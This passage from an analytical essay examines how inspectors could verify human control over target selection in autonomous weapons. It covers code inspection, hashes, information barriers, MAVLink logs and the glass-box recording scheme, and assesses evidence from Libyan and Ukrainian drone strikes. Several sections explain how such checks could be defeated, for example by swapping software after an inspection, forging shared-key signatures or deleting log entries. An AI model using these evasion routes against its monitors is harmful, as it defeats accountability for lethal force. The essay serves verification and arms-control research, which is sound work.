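The investigation had several advantages that a weapons inspector might lack. The authorities had already accused Volkswagen, and Felix Domke, who joined the team, had helped to analyse the mechanism in one model. The test cycles were public, so the researchers knew which curves would be evidence of cheating. Hundreds of software versions shared a supplier and a standard curve function, so a method that worked on one could work on many. Most importantly, the researchers had the software and much of its documentation, which an army is unlikely to make public.

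The weapons inspector's task is easier in one respect. An automatic start has to end in the selection of an object, so the inspector knows where in the program to begin and needn't guess which test the developer had in mind. Finding a route from the detector's top candidate to the tracker's start function is enough to show that the software can start tracking automatically, whatever the purpose of that option.

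### Better trials and a duty to declare

Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego news release that testing on rollers was "just not enough anymore". Other investigators have tried to make the tests more revealing. *VW defeat devices*, from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions control by testing vehicles, without reading the code. The organization tried the method on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. An inspector in the harbour could similarly vary one condition at a time and look for a change in behaviour that the developer cannot explain. This would help the inspector decide which part of the code to read first.

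But seeing how a system behaves in a trial doesn't settle whether a rule permits that behaviour. The British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road after the scandal, according to an article from the University of Michigan. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. The manufacturers replied that their devices fell under legal exemptions, some of which are valid. The same dispute could arise over weapons. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and artillery, so their proposal would allow a tracker in those systems to start automatically.

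American emissions law deals with part of this problem before the test. The ICCT (2016) explains that manufacturers must give the regulator a list of all *auxiliary emission control devices*, the mechanisms that alter emissions control in particular conditions. They must state what each device senses and justify its use. A weapons agreement could require a similar declaration of every part of the program that can start a track or move one to another object. The inspector would then compare the code with the declaration. Undeclared code of this kind would be a violation even if nobody could prove it had been used. It would be no easier to find, but inspectors would not have to argue about its purpose.

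### Making the program easier to check

The simplest way to answer the sceptics is to leave the detector out. If the harbour program contains only a template tracker and a mouse handler, it has no list of boats and so can't pick a top candidate. The inspector can then check that the detector is absent, which is usually easier than examining every path through a program that includes one.

Without a detector, the officer would lose the boxes on the screen, and clicks would no longer snap to a target. Leaving it out would not quite rule out autonomous selection, because a motion sensor or a radar could still supply a seed. It would also do little about Altmann's worry that the owner will load something else later, because a computer that can run a modern tracker may well be able to run a detector. A manufacturer could install a computer with too little capacity for a detector, but detectors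 keep getting smaller, so one might run on that computer while the weapon is still in use.

The inspector reads source code, but the camera runs machine code, which might not match that source. *Reproducible builds* help the inspector check for a mismatch. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. The inspector can then compile the code that the harbour office handed over and compare the result with the office's compiled copy. If the two match, whatever the inspector established about the source also applies to that copy, as long as the compiler is trustworthy.

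Developers often have to prepare the software so that an inspector can rebuild an identical program file from the source code, because compilers may write the date or a folder name into the file. Training a network again seldom gives exactly the same weights, so the inspector can't rely on recreating the weights file and must keep a record of the one that was examined.

That record can be a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. On a later visit, the inspector calculates the hash of the installed program and compares it with the earlier value. If the camera reports its own hash, the result is only as reliable as the camera's software, so the inspector needs to read the storage directly or use a component that both sides trust.

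A new version of the detector changes the hash even if nothing about selection has changed, and somebody must then inspect the new version. If the hash covers the settings file, the officer can't raise the threshold without causing a mismatch, but if the file is left out, someone could turn on the auto-lock flag without changing the hash. Separate hashes for the code, the weights and the settings would at least show which of them had changed. Changing a flag can't create an automatic route if the inspected code doesn't contain one.

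Version checks only partly address Altmann's second reason. A matching hash shows that the inspected program was installed at the time of the visit, but he is right that a different one could replace it later. The checks do add a risk of discovery. Suppose an office operates 100 cameras and has put a changed program on 5 of them. An inspector who checks 20 at random, without warning, has a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. With only one changed camera, the chance is 20 per cent. If the office can change all the programs back before the inspector arrives, the chance of discovery is close to zero.

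The decisive change to a weapon's software might be made only at the start of a war, when no inspector would be present. Altmann therefore prefers to check after an attack whether a person controlled the attack.

### Lessons from nuclear disarmament

His other reason, intrusiveness, has a close parallel in nuclear disarmament. An inspector who wants to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a warhead must not learn how the warhead works. The United Kingdom and Norway have worked on this problem since 2007, in the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a device called an *information barrier*, which measures the gamma radiation from the container and compares it with the material the host has declared. The device shows a green light if the declared material is present and a red light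 if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes the measurements.

An inspector cannot trust a coloured light if they suspect that the host has rigged it. The two countries therefore designed the device together, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial components. Before use, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module, and can take the replaced module away to examine it thoroughly. After use, every module except the one that processed the data could be available for further checks.

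Both prototypes worked in a June 2009 exercise in Norway, in which the countries swapped roles and a cobalt source stood in for the warhead material. But the participants did not authenticate the equipment that the host supplied, so the exercise tested the measurements more than the reasons for trusting them.

In a follow-up paper, also called *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, Norway and the United Kingdom (2015) reported that the device could now analyse real plutonium in a laboratory. They had written software for the same calculation in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to machine code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. The governments still called the device a research tool. They described authenticating equipment, and then watching it so that nobody could alter it, as elaborate and time-consuming. A later paper, *Improving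 Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, proposes a modular, reprogrammable barrier whose equipment and software come from separate sources.

The information barrier shows that one device can be designed to meet competing needs for secrecy and evidence, but weapon software would be harder to inspect. The barrier performs one fixed calculation, and its designers kept it simple so that others could check it. A drone's software has to fly the aircraft, process images and communicate, and its owner will want to update it during a war. Eight years of cooperation between two friendly governments produced only a research tool for the simpler task, so routine inspection of an adversary's targeting software is a long way off.

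The same idea could still apply to code. Two governments could agree on an analysis program and run it on the secret source code, using a computer that both had examined. It would show only a green light if every start required an operator's action, and a red light otherwise. The inspectors would learn nothing about the sensors or the detector. They would also not learn the reason for a red light. The tracker might be able to start automatically, or the program might have failed to resolve some harmless code. The owner would then have to rewrite the code or reveal some of it.

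A green light would apply only to the code the host chose to submit. Specialists in warhead verification discussed the equivalent difficulty at a workshop in London in 2011. They call the question of how to ensure that an item entering the process is what its owner claims the initialization problem. Reproducible builds and hashes could link the analysed code to the installed program, but the inspector would still need access to the weapon's storage.

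Norway and the United Kingdom report that in another of their joint exercises, in 2010, the hosts withheld the building plans for security reasons and restricted where the inspectors could walk. As a result, the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not identify the routes by which someone might have diverted material. An inspector who receives only the tracker's part of a program has much the same problem, because the call that starts a track may come from a part the owner withheld.

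## Records that tie a track to an operator

Inspectors who can't be sure which software a weapon will run next month can still investigate who chose the target in a past attack, but they need records to do so. Many civilian drones produce some in ordinary operation, and the message format is public, so anyone can check how much it reveals about the operator.

### What a tracking command contains

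MAVLink is an open protocol through which drones, cameras and ground stations exchange short messages. If the harbour office put its camera on a small drone and the officer drew a box around a boat, the ground station would send the camera a command to track that rectangle. In MAVLink's published message definitions, this command contains the corners of the box, as fractions of the image's width and height, and the number of the camera. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, boat A's detection box would run from (0.469, 0.556) to (0.531, 0.611). A similar command takes a point and a radius, which suits a click.

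The command has no field for the person who made the choice. It also has no time stamp, although a program that saves the command can add its time of arrival. The `target_system` field contains the number of the machine that should carry out the command, so it does not identify the operator.

According to MAVLink's *Camera Protocol v2*, every message also has a header with two numbers, one for the system that sent it and one for the component within that system. A ground station and a second computer on board the drone should have different numbers, so an inspector who found that every tracking command in a log came from the onboard computer would have some evidence that software started the tracks. However, the onboard computer may only have passed on the officer's clicks.

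A command from the ground station is just as ambiguous, because any program running there could have sent it. *GimbalManagerCameraTrack*, from the widely used robot software toolkit ROS, defines a service that lets other programs send the same commands to track a point or a rectangle. ArduPilot's *Control a Camera* states that the open-source autopilot has supported both commands since version 4.5.0. A program that takes the top candidate could therefore send the same message as a click. The log records that a request arrived, where the box was and the number the sender gave, but not whether an operator clicked.

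The camera reports on the track in separate messages, which the ground station has to request. They show whether tracking is active and where the tracked point or rectangle is in the image. They have no time stamp and no field for the source of the original tracking request.

Comparing the two kinds of message can still be useful. If the camera reports an active track and the log contains no earlier command, either the camera selected the object itself or the log is incomplete. Gaps are harder to find in the tracking reports than in still photographs, because the reports have no running number. The camera gives each photograph a time, a position and a running number, so the ground station can detect a missing one and request it again.

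### Why a signature may not identify the sender

MAVLink also allows systems to sign their messages. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes it, the drone and the ground station share a secret key of 32 bytes. The sender combines the key with the message and the time, calculates a hash with the standard SHA-256 function, and attaches the first 48 bits:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + time)

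The message here includes its header and an error-checking code. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results match, the sender must have had the key.

Signing commands with a key held at both ends protects the drone against commands from outsiders, but the drone's own computer could also calculate a valid signature for a tracking command. An inspector who sees the signature later can't tell which end produced it, let alone which officer was on duty.

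The signature will often be missing from the log anyway. MAVLink advises developers to remove it before saving messages, so that attackers can't collect many signatures and use them against the system. In PX4, another open-source autopilot, signing is off by default and has no effect until someone installs a key, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Ordinary logs were designed to help engineers find faults, not to prove to a foreign inspector that a person had clicked.

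### The glass box, step by step

Gubrud and Altmann designed a record for that purpose. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) explains that inspectors would verify that an accountable person controlled each use of force, instead of looking for an autonomous mode in the weapon. An article in Lawfare supports this approach because traditional arms control concentrates on production and acquisition, which look the same whether or not a drone's code leaves the choice of target to a person.

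The scheme in the 2013 paper by Gubrud and Altmann, with a few details that Altmann added in 2024, works like this:

1. The operator and the commander each have a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon does not operate without these keys, and each person is responsible for keeping control of their own.
2. The control station records the video and data on the operator's screen, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls.
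3. The station sets aside the part of this recording that runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to engage.
4. A *glass box* at the station stores a hash of that part together with the time of the command. The pair is called a *use of force identifier*. The name "glass box" refers to the open design of its hardware and software, in contrast to a black box.
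5. The station sends the identifier to another glass box on the weapon. This second box also detects the shot or launch, and stores its time with a hash of the weapon's own data.
6. The state keeps the full recordings. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit periodically to copy the identifiers and check that the boxes work.
7. If there is a question about an attack, the organization asks the state for the recording, calculates the hash again and compares it with its copy.

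Altmann expects the last step to come months after the attack, though probably not much more than a year. The organization could choose attacks at random or in response to a suspicion. His examples of suspicious signs are a reaction that seems too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

The hash prevents the state from later replacing the recording with a more convenient one. But it doesn't guarantee that the recording is accurate, and it protects only what the box has already processed. Until the inspectors copy the identifier, they also depend on the box, which the state holds.

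The keys identify the people who were supposed to be in control, and the view of the operator's hands connects those people to the command. Together, they would document the "chain of human command and control" in the Geneva draft, a phrase that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots discusses in its statement *Box V* (2026). Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is "difficult" to prove that a particular person gave a command. They claim only that a state can produce evidence of the command that is hard to forge.

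### Which orders of events pass

The scheme requires the station's time stamp to be earlier than the weapon's, because a command can't cause a shot that has already happened. The identifier must also be in the weapon's box, to show that this weapon was in contact with this station. The examples below use invented times and assume the clocks agree.

| Case | Command to engage | Shot | Identifier reaches the weapon | Result |
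|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remote attack | 12:00:00 | 12:00:02 | 12:00:03 | Passes |
| Command follows the shot | 12:00:04 | 12:00:02 | 12:00:05 | Fails, because the command came too late |
| No command | None | 12:00:02 | Never | Fails |
| Link fails after the command | 12:00:00 | 12:00:02 | Never | Right order, but no proof of a link |
| Long delay | 12:00:00 | 12:09:00 | 12:00:01 | Passes, although nine minutes went by |

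A pass means that the command could have caused the shot. To conclude that it did, the inspectors must also confirm from the recording that the operator selected the object that the weapon hit. The long delay passes because Gubrud and Altmann set no maximum interval. In that case, the identifier proves that a link existed at noon, but not that it still existed nine minutes later.

The test also depends on two clocks agreeing. If the weapon's clock were three seconds slow, the shot in the ordinary attack would be recorded at 11:59:59, and a lawful attack would fail the test. If it were three seconds fast, the shot that came before its command would pass. Clock errors are a practical concern because, according to MAVLink's documentation, a device may not know the correct time when it starts up and may have to wait for a satellite signal.

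Gubrud and Altmann have the station send the identifier immediately after the engagement. If it sent an identifier with the command instead, the clocks would matter less. The weapon's box could store that identifier before the shot, and the order of entries in the box would show whether the identifier or the shot came first.

### When the operator loses contact

Altmann regards the identifier in the weapon's box as proof that a link existed at the time of the engagement. Requiring such a link is hard to reconcile with one of the main uses of a tracker in a weapon, which is to keep following the operator's target without further help. InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* notes that drones that keep moving towards their targets after losing contact are useful when an enemy disrupts the control signal.

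Suppose an operator designates a vehicle at 12:00:00, jamming cuts the link at 12:00:05, and the weapon strikes at 12:00:20. If the station sends the identifier only after the strike, the identifier never arrives. The box of a weapon that had chosen the vehicle itself would also lack the identifier. The attack would therefore fail the test because the link was down, even though a person picked out the individual target.

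Recording the moment of designation would solve part of this problem. The station already starts recording before the operator selects the target, so the main change would be to time-stamp the selection and send an identifier with the seed. The weapon's box would store both, along with the image on which the track began, and confirm receipt. When the weapon struck, the box would add an entry referring to the designation. Inspectors could then establish that a person had supplied the seed while the link was working, even if the link failed a moment later.

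The record would also show how long the weapon had been out of contact, here 15 seconds. The treaty would need to specify how long is acceptable. Gubrud and Altmann want the operator to have positive control of both selection and engagement, and to refuse to use a system that does not provide it. An operator could select the target and order the attack before the link fails, but could not call it off if a school bus then pulled up beside the vehicle. Ireland's concern in Geneva, that a judgement becomes outdated as the system runs, applies even when the designation is perfectly recorded.

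### When the tracker changes objects

If the tracker switches from boat A to boat C behind a tug, the record of the officer's click still shows boat A. To connect the click with the final object, the inspector also needs a record of what happened in between.

The positions alone would take up little space. One of MAVLink's tracking reports contains 32 bytes of data, so 30 reports a second amount to less than a kilobyte per second. If the positions jump from one side of the harbour to the other between two frames, the tracker has almost certainly changed objects. But if C appears just where the program predicted A would be, the positions look smooth, and the inspector needs pictures from before and after the gap to notice the switch.

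It would make sense to record each re-detection as a new selection, with the candidates, their scores and the rule that chose among them. If the operator approved the new candidate, the record can include the approval. If the link was down, the inspector would know that software made the choice, because nobody could have approved it. A treaty might allow the weapon to continue only if it found the same object again, or might require it to break off once it lost the track. The second rule is much easier to check, since nobody has to decide from a few blurred frames whether two vehicles are the same.

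### Weapons that do not come back

Many armed drones destroy themselves when they strike, along with any recorder on board. Altmann proposes that these drones instead send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate and store both hashes. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work.

This arrangement needs a link in the last seconds, when jamming may be at its worst. In the vehicle example, the station would have the designation and the first 5 seconds of the track but not the remaining 15, so it would have no record of any switch to another object in that time. A stronger memory unit might survive the impact, but somebody would have to find it, and the other side may have the wreckage.

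Investigators therefore have to decide how to interpret a missing record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a heavily jammed area 60 per cent of operator-designated attacks and 90 per cent of autonomous ones leave no record from the weapon. An investigator who began with even odds and found no record should raise the probability of autonomous selection from 50 per cent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

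A missing record from the control station is much more suspicious. The station usually survives the attack, and it doesn't need a link to save its own screen and commands. If a state has recordings of 98 of its last 100 strikes, it should at least have to explain why the other two are missing. A treaty could require that explanation and treat an unexplained gap in the station's records as a violation in itself. Otherwise a state might be better off losing an embarrassing record than handing it over.

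Recent designs for civilian software make it harder to remove an entry unnoticed. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that chains the entries in its audit log by including in each one the hash of the one before. If someone deletes entry 57, the hash stored in entry 58 no longer matches the entry before it. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a *Merkle tree*, which combines the hashes of all entries in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log. The system signs this top hash at regular intervals so that outsiders can check it.

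If a treaty organization received the top hash every hour, a state could not delete the record of yesterday's attack without detection. It could still delete entries made since the last hash was sent. Neither design helps if the event was never logged.

### A click that only approves

The glass box would show more about an approval than a command log does, because it stores what was on the screen. Inspectors could see whether the program had highlighted boat A before the officer clicked on it, how long the suggestion had been there, and how many other boats were visible. They could also check whether the commander had enough information without relying on the machine's own assessment. Gubrud and Altmann say a commander who lacks this information must hold fire. If the recording shows a labelled symbol on a map and no picture of the object, the commander did not get that information from the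 screen.

No camera can record whether the operator thought about the choice, and people sometimes accept wrong suggestions even when they have time to check them. *Context Lineage Assurance* addresses a related problem in security reviews of cloud services for the US government. Software gathers the evidence, a person approves it, and a log binds each approval to the evidence it concerns. The person then can't deny having approved it or claim to have seen something different. For a weapon, such a log would be better evidence of who was responsible for the choice than of whether the operator had exercised any judgement.

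### Signed designations and trusted hardware

A *public-key* signature could close the gap left by MAVLink's shared key. The operator would have a private key for making signatures, and everyone else would have a matching public key that can only check them. The weapon could then verify that a designation came from the operator's key but couldn't produce the signature itself. If the signature covered the image, the seed and the time, nobody could later attach it to another boat. The private key could stay inside a physical token, like the identity keys in the glass-box scheme, with a button that the operator has to press for each designation. Without the button, a program at the station might use the token whenever it was left plugged in.

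Inspectors would also need to know whose key it was. *NovaFabric* can require one person to propose a change and another to approve it, and it checks each signature against a list of trusted identities. According to its documentation, this protection is only as strong as the list, because whoever controls the list decides which key is assigned to which person. In an army, the state would control it. A treaty organization could ask for a copy of the public keys in advance, which would stop the state from inventing an operator afterwards, but it would still have to trust the state's claim that the key belonged to a person and not to a program.

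*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes building legal rules into the machine. A responsible person approves a mission plan, and the system registers this approval cryptographically. Before launch, the control system sends the device the rules it must apply on its own. When the device regains contact, it returns a record that links each decision to the set of rules the device applied. The paper illustrates this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone whose chips enforce the plan, and leaves the application to lethal weapons for a later paper.

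This design copes well with a lost link, as long as the device comes back. But a signature on a mission plan shows a different act from a signature on a seed. If the plan is to "search this area for boats", the person has approved a description, and the software still selects the individual boat. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the commander's judgement as applying to each engagement before the system acts, at the system's speed. Under the chair's reading in Geneva, such a system would still be autonomous. An inspector should therefore check what the person signed before giving the signature any weight.

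### Secrecy, cost and political will

Armed forces may object that records of their attacks would help an enemy. Altmann agrees that monitoring a battle as it happens would be too intrusive, so in his scheme the state keeps the recordings and releases them only when they no longer matter to the fighting. Nobody can reconstruct a recording from its hash, so he argues that even a thief who stole the organization's whole database would learn nothing useful. The scheme also doesn't require a state to hand over source code, which Turkey was anxious to avoid in Geneva.

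This works for the recordings but not for the time stamps. A list of identifiers from each station would show how many attacks the station had carried out and when, which an enemy might well find useful. The state could hide the number by sending only one top hash a day for all its attacks, but then the organization would have no list from which to choose attacks at random.

Gubrud and Altmann also expect a state to reveal selected details of a recording and have the organization verify them. A single hash doesn't allow this, because checking it requires the complete recording. The station would have to calculate separate hashes for the screen, the commands and the view of the hands, and combine them, as a Merkle tree does. The state could then disclose the commands and keep the video secret.

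Altmann considers the added cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. They would have to add the hash calculation, the glass boxes and a way to read them, using software that is already widely used. His argument is convincing for a large drone that flies for years, but less so for small drones that an army uses once, because every weapon would need its own box and the treaty organization would have to register it. Relying on the station's recorder would be cheaper, but the evidence from the final approach would be lost.

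Altmann thinks the main obstacle is political will. Governments would have to see a ban on autonomous weapons as being in their own security interest, and then they would want to demonstrate their compliance. They would also benefit from the records, which they could use to refute false accusations. But his example of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty suggests that a technical solution may not be enough. Verification was a major point of dispute when the American Senate rejected that treaty in 1999. The National Academies published reports on the technical issues in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

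The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, urged states to stop waiting for the consensus that the Geneva talks require. It wants a coalition of willing states to act before armed forces come to depend on autonomous weapons. Such a coalition could at least test the recorders on its own members' drones, though the tests would provide no evidence about states outside it.

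Altmann also suggests that states could record their attacks voluntarily, without a treaty, and deposit hashes of the recordings with an intermediary they trust, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. In 2024 he wrote that the boxes still needed basic development, tests in simulation and a systematic study of cheating.

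## What has been established about drones in use

The glass box is still a proposal, so outsiders have to judge drones in combat from wreckage, soldiers' accounts and company publicity. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in a war or from a company selling a product. It usually shows what was inside a drone much more clearly than who or what selected its target.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

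In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Kargu-2, a Turkish-made attack drone, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, cites the case to show that autonomous weapons now exist. He adds that Ismail Demir, Turkey's president of defence industries, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology.

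The quoted phrase "remotely engaged" could describe an operator who watched the drone's video and clicked on each target, or software that found the soldiers far from any operator. Demir concedes the capability but disputes that it was used. The exchange doesn't establish who or what selected the soldiers. That would require the memory of a recovered drone or a recording from its control station, and Kallenborn cites neither.

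### What a wreck can reveal

Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, thinks investigators could learn a good deal about a drone's autonomy from its hardware. If a recovered drone seems unable to receive remote input, he regards that as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. He also regards the lack of a chip designed for AI as strong evidence that a drone has no autonomous capabilities. He considers the presence of such a chip inconclusive, because a drone may need it for guidance in the last seconds even when a person selects the target.

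A person may have chosen the target even if the drone has no receiver. If nothing on board can take a command, nobody chose the target during the flight, but somebody may have loaded the coordinates of one building or a picture of one parked aircraft before launch. Investigators must also be sure that the drone never had a receiver. An antenna can break off in a crash, and some drones take commands through a fibre-optic cable and need no antenna.

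Suppose investigators recover 100 drones (the numbers are invented). For 60 of them, an operator selected the target over a radio link. For 25, somebody loaded one specific object before launch, and for the other 15, software selected an object from a list of types. If only the 60 radio-controlled drones have receivers, a drone without one must be among the remaining 40. The probability of autonomous selection rises from 15 per cent to

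15 / (25 + 15) = 37.5 per cent

It is still more likely, at 62.5 per cent, that a person chose the object before launch.

The software can help to separate these two possibilities. Suppose investigators find a list of target types, or class filter, in 14 of the 15 autonomous drones and in 5 of the 25 drones with a preloaded target, where the software uses it to correct the aim at the end. A drone with such a list and no receiver then has a probability of 14/19, or 74 per cent, of having selected its target by software. The list is much better evidence in a drone that nobody can contact in flight than in one with an operator, where it is very weak evidence because it may serve only to keep the operator's screen clear.

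Kallenborn's inference from a missing AI chip seems too strong. The Harpy, for instance, selects radars without image recognition, and Kallenborn himself mentions that hobbyists with basic programming skills have built autonomous paintball turrets. A drone without an AI chip is unlikely to run a large, fast image detector, but it could use a simpler rule to select targets on an ordinary processor.

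### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

A case from 2026 offers far more physical evidence than the one in Libya. On 6 July, a Russian Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported the case for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. A photo caption with the article is worded more cautiously than the headline, and attributes even the claim that the drone contained an Nvidia chip to Ukrainian officials.

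Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile outlet, lists the grounds on which Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators concluded that software had selected the target. They had examined the remains of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. The findings support different parts of the conclusion:

| Finding | Basis | What it supports | What it leaves open |
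|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna for contact with an operator | Wreckage | No radio control in flight | Whether a person chose the object before launch |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | Ukrainian air defence | No operator watching live video by radio | Whether a person chose the object before launch |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | Wreckage and photographs | Enough computing power for a detector | What the software did with it |
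| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian experts' reading of the module | Navigation by camera | How the drone's final target was set |
| Code listing types of target | Ukrainian experts' reading of the module | Software able to select objects of those types | Which object it selected on 6 July, if any |

An operator can click on an object in a drone's picture only if the drone transmits that picture. Unless the drones trailed cables, their radio silence therefore makes it very unlikely that an operator designated targets during the flight, even if the investigators who found no antennas overlooked a small receiver.

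Nvidia has confirmed the hardware independently of the Ukrainian government. It recognized its own modules in photographs of the recovered drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The claims about the software depend on Ukrainian experts, who could read it because the module was unencrypted. That may not happen often; Kallenborn warns that military drones may have sophisticated encryption or destroy themselves to keep investigators out.

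The evidence is also weaker for the drone that killed people than for the type in general. Officials showed reporters two largely intact Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. Meduza notes that the wreck of the fatal drone does not appear in the reporters' article. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered modules from the attack and from intact test drones, and that none carried encryption. The investigators may well have read the same code in both, but outsiders have only the officials' word about the fatal drone.

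Even in the Ukrainian account, people made part of the choice, though reports differ on how much. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the operators directed the drone towards a specific petrol station. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, they sent it to the general vicinity. Tom's Hardware writes that the software selected the final "aim point", while Meduza describes a final "target", such as a propane tank.

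These differences matter for the United Nations characterization, which makes an exception when people determine the specific target. If the target was the petrol station, the operators had chosen it, and the software selected only the point to hit. If the target was a tank that the operators had never seen, the software selected the target. A drone sent to the general vicinity might also have found a tank at some other site. The code could help show which of these happened, since it should contain a rule for when the drone finds no tank at the station.

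According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The point of impact therefore doesn't show which object had been selected, and the deaths aren't evidence that the software had selected people. Investigators presumably named propane tanks because the code listed them and the station had some. A saved list of detections from the last seconds would be better evidence, but none of these accounts mentions one.

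Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians under fully autonomous targeting. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) attributed a similar conclusion to experts. By October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) stated as fact that debris analysis had shown that the drone chose its own target. The evidence makes autonomous selection of a tank or similar object the most likely explanation. An examination by a laboratory outside Ukraine, with a copy of the module's memory, would make this conclusion much firmer.

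### The same computer in other weapons

Investigators have found the Jetson Orin in several Russian weapons, which may use it for different purposes. Tom's Hardware lists three besides the Molniya. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, took apart a V2U attack drone and found the module on a Chinese circuit board. A Ukrainian general reported it in the MS001, an upgraded Shahed long-range drone. In August 2026, HUR reported it in the S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile.

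The hardware provides evidence about how Russia gets parts, but not about what the program did with a camera image. HUR published markings that date the missile's module to March 2025. The Insider points out that this was after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. Parts can be identified and traced to their origins by groups such as Conflict Armament Research, which Kallenborn cites as experienced in this work.

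An army could use the module for at least three functions: navigating, following an object that an operator has marked, and selecting an object. HUR concluded that the V2U navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, and that it also selects targets. A Ukrainian source who writes as Polkovnyk HSH, quoted by United24 Media, compared the module's role in the V2U and a new Shahed to that of a self-guiding warhead, which steers the weapon at the end of its flight.

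Communication equipment is ambiguous too. International Business Times reports that the V2U has an Intel wireless adapter and that the MS001 has equipment for coordinating with other drones. The adapter might carry an operator's commands, link the drone to others in its group or help technicians load data before launch. Investigators can therefore learn more from the absence of a receiver than from its presence. Vladyslav Klochkov, the general who described the MS001, wrote that it "doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks", but the parts he listed would also suit a drone that flies to an assigned place and corrects its aim there.

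### Target lock in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian drones still have an operator and a radio link, and use software to cope with losing the link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes machine vision that lets a drone store an image of a target and stay locked onto it as the target moves. Business Insider reported on this "target lock" in 2026, and the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН retold the report in detail. A person identifies a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, which corrects the course as the target moves. If jamming cuts the video or command link, the drone can continue towards the marked object.

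Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that automatic tracking of a target chosen by the operator is very useful because operators often lose the signal before impact. Jamming can cause this, as can a steep dive or sharp manoeuvre that turns a Starlink terminal's antenna away from the satellite. The fact that a drone was out of contact when it struck is therefore little evidence that it selected the target itself.

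Zhluktenko also said that all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the control loop "to a large extent". He is well informed, but he serves in the armed forces he was describing, and his wording allows for exceptions. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the same report, Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in an autonomous mode as early as 2024. Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

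Some official descriptions are too vague to classify. Ukraine's defence ministry says a drone called LITAVR has a system that "identifies the target" and guides the drone to impact, while the operator controls only its speed in the last phase. This could mean that the system finds a target again after an operator has marked it, or that the system chooses the target itself. The ministry was clearer in June 2026 about an interceptor drone for which a company had automated 95 per cent of the work. It said that the operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the system does the rest. Selection is part of the remaining 5 per cent, so the mode cannot be inferred from the percentage.

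It is unclear whether people or software selected the individual aircraft in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025. Ukraine said that when some of the drones lost their signal, they continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the route, but if a drone lost contact before its operator had marked an aircraft, software may have selected one. International Business Times instead mentions a "designated target", which would mean that somebody had already chosen it. Neither account explains how the software distinguished one aircraft from another.

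A drone that loses its link doesn't have to attack. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company, told Business Insider that its Blaze interceptor destroys itself if the connection breaks, and that a person has to confirm each attack. If that is right, the software could lock onto the wrong aircraft but could not complete the attack without a connection. Zhluktenko's remarks don't cover what happens when another drone's tracker loses the marked object behind a building.

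### Who selects the Hornet's target

The best-known drone with target lock is the Hornet, from Perennial Autonomy, an American company backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ukrainian forces have flown it since spring 2025, mainly against Russian supply vehicles. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, an analysis for the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, reports that on-screen prompts show the operator what types of object the software has found, and the operator then decides which object to attack.

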